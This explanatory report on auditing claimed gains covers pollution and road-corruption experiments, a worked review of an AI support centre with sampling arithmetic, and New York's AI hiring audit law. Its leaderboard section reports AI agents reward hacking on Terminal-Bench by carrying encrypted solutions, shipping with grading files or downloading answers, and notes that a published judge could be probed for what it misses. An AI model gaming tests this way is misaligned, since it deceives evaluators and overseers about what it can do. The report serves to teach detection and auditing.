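About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop. Accurate reports put them at the greatest risk of punishment, because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant slightly over the limit but usually took severe action when a reading was more than ten times the limit. The size of the drop is uncertain because the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

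The reform would have looked like a failure to an official who watched only the most obvious headline metric, the reported compliance rate. That rate was 15 percentage points lower under the new rules, even though plants were putting less pollution into the water. The true compliance rate in the final survey was only 2.7 points higher, which could easily be chance.

The trial cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. They also warn the results might weaken over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

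### Road audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, varied the chance of an audit instead of the auditor's pay. The study covered 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a road with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and present their findings at an open village meeting.

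To measure how much money went missing, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Olken's team also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost during construction, so the team built four short test roads to measure the loss. About 27.7% of the road money was missing in the villages that faced only the usual small chance of an audit, and 19.2% in the others. The estimated effect ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method, and Olken settles on about 8.

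Nearly a fifth of the money was missing even where an audit was certain. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or a missing receipt, and did not prove theft. The paperwork was still informative, since villages with better administrative scores tended to have less money missing, but even complete receipts cannot show how much gravel went into the road.

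The villages overstated quantities but rarely prices. Anyone can look up the price of sand, but few people can tell how much of it lies under a road. Auditors of automated systems should likewise concentrate on the part of a figure that is hardest to check. At the hypothetical support centre, auditors can easily verify the number of queries, but not whether the software resolved them.

Some officials may also have benefited in another way, by hiring relatives. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in villages that were certain to be audited than in the others. This is a large difference, since only about 30% of households had such work. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs. Olken leans towards nepotism as the explanation, but notes that officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work.

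Olken also tested supervision by villagers. In some villages, the team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, perhaps because workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had the same personal stake in the gravel. An auditor who relies on users' complaints may similarly hear about large losses to individuals but miss small losses spread across all users.

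### A review in eight steps

The following steps combine the lessons of the two experiments with the methods in the earlier sections. The example is the support centre, which handles 10,000 queries a month. Its automated resolution rate rose from 60% to 80% after an upgrade.

1. State the claim and what would refute it. "The resolution rate rose by 20 points" is true whether or not customers got help, because the software does the counting. The auditor and the managers agree on a claim they can test: the software now solves 20 more problems per 100 queries without help from staff. They also agree that the claim fails if the whole confidence interval for the gain is below 15 points.
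2. Secure access. The auditor needs the complete logs for a month before the upgrade and a month after it, the second queue's records, the history of the timer settings and permission to phone customers. It is easier to get all this, and the right to publish the findings, before anyone can guess the result.
3. Draw a random sample of the reported resolutions from each month. The auditor should draw it from a complete list and keep every selected case, even if its record is missing or confusing.
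4. Read the record of each sampled query to see how it ended and who did the work. This reveals queries that the timer closed or that staff finished in another queue.
5. Re-score the outcomes. Someone phones the customers to ask whether their problem is gone, and reviewers who do not know the date of a transcript judge whether the answer was right.
6. Observe the people who use the system. A few days with the second queue may reveal help that leaves no record, such as an agent who settles a query in a phone call. If so, the auditor goes back to the sampled cases and asks about it.
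7. Search for displaced costs, such as customers' time or extra refunds from another department's budget.
8. Report the corrected figure beside the original one, with its margin of error and a list of what the review could not check.

Order matters most in the early steps. An auditor who browses the logs before drawing the sample will be tempted to include the most striking cases, and managers who define the claim after seeing the results can choose one that passes.

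Customers who contacted the centre before the upgrade may no longer remember whether the software helped them. An organisation that expects to claim a gain should therefore phone a sample of customers before it changes the system. If the review leads to a repair, such as a longer timer, the auditor should repeat steps 3 to 5 on a new month of data, as the repaired benchmark tasks needed fresh attempts. Between reviews, the centre could track repeat contacts as a guardrail metric.

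### How many cases to read

If a fault affects a share p of all cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty case, an auditor needs to review at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) randomly chosen cases, where p is the fault rate. If p is 1%, this comes to 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 cases.

| Share of cases with the fault | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
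|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of cases hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. A sample of 299 works about as well for a million queries as for 10,000. If the auditor reads 299 cases and finds no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the 3/n rule.

The formula holds only if the reader recognises every fault and the cases are independent. A reader who notices only half the faults will detect a 1% fault in 0.5% of cases, and so needs 598 cases. If one faulty update caused all the errors on a single afternoon, 299 queries from a different afternoon would contain none of them.

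### A corrected figure for the support centre

The auditor usually needs more cases to estimate the size of a gain than to find out whether a fault exists. Suppose the auditor draws 600 reported resolutions from each month and gets these results.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Reported resolutions | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Cases sampled | 600 | 600 |
| False resolutions in the sample | 100 (16.7%) | 180 (30%) |
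| Estimated real resolutions | 5,000 | 5,600 |
| Share of all 10,000 queries | 50% | 56% |

The estimated gain is 6 points instead of 20. Its standard error combines the uncertainty from the two samples. In percentage points, these are

before: 60 × √(0.167 × 0.833 / 600) = 0.91

after: 80 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 600) = 1.50

together: √(0.91² + 1.50²) = 1.75.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 2.6 to 9.4 points. The whole interval is below 15, so the managers' claim fails. It is also above zero, so the upgrade did help. With only 100 cases from each month, the interval would have run from about −2 to 14.

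The interval covers only sampling error. Suppose the auditor reached everyone in the earlier sample, but 30 customers in the later one never answered the phone, and the auditor provisionally counted them among the 180 false resolutions. If all 30 had got their answer, the later rate would be 60% and the gain 10 points. The claim would still fail, but the report should give the figures under both assumptions. The auditor should also read some of the queries that the software passed to staff, in case it had already solved a few of them.

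### Choosing cases on purpose

Random samples are a slow way to find rare problems. Suppose the software seriously misled 20 of the month's 10,000 customers. A random sample of 300 queries would have about a 45% chance of including at least one of them. If 500 customers wrote back to complain, including 15 of the 20, and the auditor read a random 100 of those 500 queries, the chance of finding at least one would be over 95%.

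Targeted sampling is better when one case is enough to justify action, or when the auditor wants to know how a fault happens rather than how often. But targeted sampling gives a poor estimate of the overall rate. In this example, 3% of the customers who complained had been seriously misled, compared with 0.2% of all customers. OpenAI's first audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same limitation because it picked tasks that a model had often failed.

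Flags help an auditor find serious errors quickly, but they don't show how many errors remain in the unflagged cases. To estimate that as well, an auditor can draw separate random samples from the flagged and unflagged cases. For example, a system might flag 500 of 10,000 queries. If a sample of 100 flagged queries contains three serious errors, there are probably about 15 among all 500. If a sample of 300 from the other 9,500 contains none, the error rate there could still be about 1%, which would mean 95 more errors.

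### Independence and access

To follow the Gujarat model, the support centre would not let the team that runs the software choose or pay the auditor. The company's board or a major client could do it, for a fee that does not depend on the findings. A second person would then back-check 20% of the sampled queries, or 240 of the 1,200, and phone those customers again. An auditor who made up the result of one call would have a one-in-five chance that someone rechecked it. For an auditor who made up ten, the chance of at least one recheck would be

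1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89%.

Not every recheck would expose the invention, because the customer might happen to give the same answer.

Changing auditors every year also has a drawback, because each new auditor has to learn how the system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a lot of effort, as it does when a financial auditor has to learn a client's books.

Even an independent auditor can miss the problem without the right records, such as the automation figures that nate's founder allegedly restricted access to. An auditor with good access may still need permission to publish, as METR did from OpenAI. A contract could require the company's approval only for confidential information and let the auditor say publicly that something was removed.

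The review should also report refusals. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, these included especially dirty plants. If three departments out of ten decline a review, the average for the other seven may be too favourable.

### Leaderboards that ask for the record

A *leaderboard* ranks AI systems by their test scores, often using results that developers submit themselves. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, tightened the rules for its 2.0 leaderboard after several cases of cheating and reward hacking. Under the rules it announced, developers must submit the trajectory of every passing attempt, and an AI judge will read them all. An attempt that exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution online, scores zero. If the developer altered the test or gave its agent information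 about specific tasks, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission.

The earlier cases differed in how deliberate they appeared. OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent and later apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent came with the files used to grade the tasks, which the company called an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both from the leaderboard but invited QuantFlow to resubmit. ForgeCode's agent sometimes downloaded solutions from the internet, and Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those attempts to zero.

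Requiring developers to submit trajectories makes it much harder to hide an unearned pass, but developers still run the test and supply the record. Terminal-Bench also plans to publish its judge so that developers can check their work before submitting it and challenge the judge's findings. This is fair to honest developers, but a dishonest one could use the judge to find out what it misses. The leaderboard could protect itself by rerunning a random sample of submissions on its own computers and having a second, private judge read the results.

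### New York's audit law

Some governments require audits by law. New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and the Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law in the United States to regulate automated tools for employment decisions. Employers who use such software must arrange an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audits look for differences by sex, race and ethnicity and do not test whether the software picks good employees. An employer therefore could not use one to prove that hiring had improved, but the law does show how a compulsory audit can fail.

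In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a secondary account, reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. In effect, the comptroller back-checked the regulator's work. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, but a few borderline cases would not explain so wide a gap.

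A summary of the audit reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the department had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. From outside, these employers look the same as those that don't use AI. Complaints cannot make up for this, because applicants often do not know that software has screened them.

National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under New York City's guidance, employers do not have to act on what a bias audit finds. They may still have a reason to, because New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise claims over discriminatory effects even where nobody intended to discriminate. If an employer publishes a bad result and changes nothing, people who sue it could use that as evidence.

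WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) predicts that the department will enforce the rules more aggressively now that it has more money and staff. For Local Law 144, stricter enforcement would help most if inspectors also checked employers that have posted nothing.

Since January 2026, employers in Illinois may not use AI in employment decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and they must tell employees when they use it. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that, as of June, the state was still drafting the detailed rules for notifying employees. A superficial audit is of little use to an employer under such a law, because whether the employer has broken the law still depends on the software's effects.

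A draft federal bill published in June 2026 would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). That could block state laws that require audits of AI developers. Rules on how employers use AI seem less likely to be affected, because the draft's wording is about development.

### Can audits avoid becoming rituals?

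Critics of auditing, including the accounting scholar Michael Power, argue that audits easily become rituals that reassure people without finding out much. Strathern's account of universities, the Indonesian auditors' lists of missing receipts and the New York audits that employers may ignore support this criticism.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI developers and their models adapt to any test that matters to them, so every test, including those regulators use, eventually loses its value. It recommends regular independent reviews of whether a metric still measures what it should, several evaluators with different incentives, and *sunset clauses*, under which a benchmark expires unless someone validates it again.

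The recommendations are sensible, but the claim that every metric decays under "sufficient optimization pressure" is hard to test because the essay gives no threshold for "sufficient" and no expected rate of decay. The Gujarat trial suggests that decay is not always permanent. After more than a decade, the audit system there was producing largely unreliable figures, but the same audit firms reported more truthfully once their incentives changed. The improvement lasted at least until the end of the two-year trial, which was too short to show whether it would have lasted longer.

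Gujarat used a common safeguard, rotating auditors, and false reports were still widespread. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, but it then needed other plants to hire it, so it still had a reason to be known as lenient. Rotation is likely to help more when somebody other than the audited organisation chooses the next auditor.

An audit works better when people know it is coming but not which cases it will cover. The Indonesian villagers knew that auditors were coming, and theft fell before most villages had been audited, so the warning itself seems to have deterred people. In Gujarat, auditors knew the chance of a back-check but not which readings it would cover. The support centre could announce that someone will phone a sample of customers every quarter without saying which customers. If managers knew the sample in advance, staff could give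 those customers special attention.

Using several kinds of evidence makes an audit harder to game. A shorter timer raises the resolution rate, but phone calls to customers would expose it. Managers could offer refunds to keep those customers happy, but the refunds would appear in the accounts. The essay warns against combining these measures into a single score, which would hide the conflicts between them and give managers a new headline metric to chase.

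The effort put into an audit should be in proportion to what depends on the figure. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, though they call the estimate tentative. At the support centre, reading 1,200 cases and back-checking 240 of them would take 240 hours at ten minutes each, plus some time for observation. If managers cut staff because they believed the full 20-point gain, they would be planning for 1,400 more solved queries a month than the software delivers. At 15 minutes of staff time each, those queries would leave the centre short by 350 staff hours a month.

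A team of five that uses AI to draft internal notes needs a much smaller review. It could read 59 drafts in an afternoon or two and have a 95% chance of seeing any fault that affects at least one draft in twenty.
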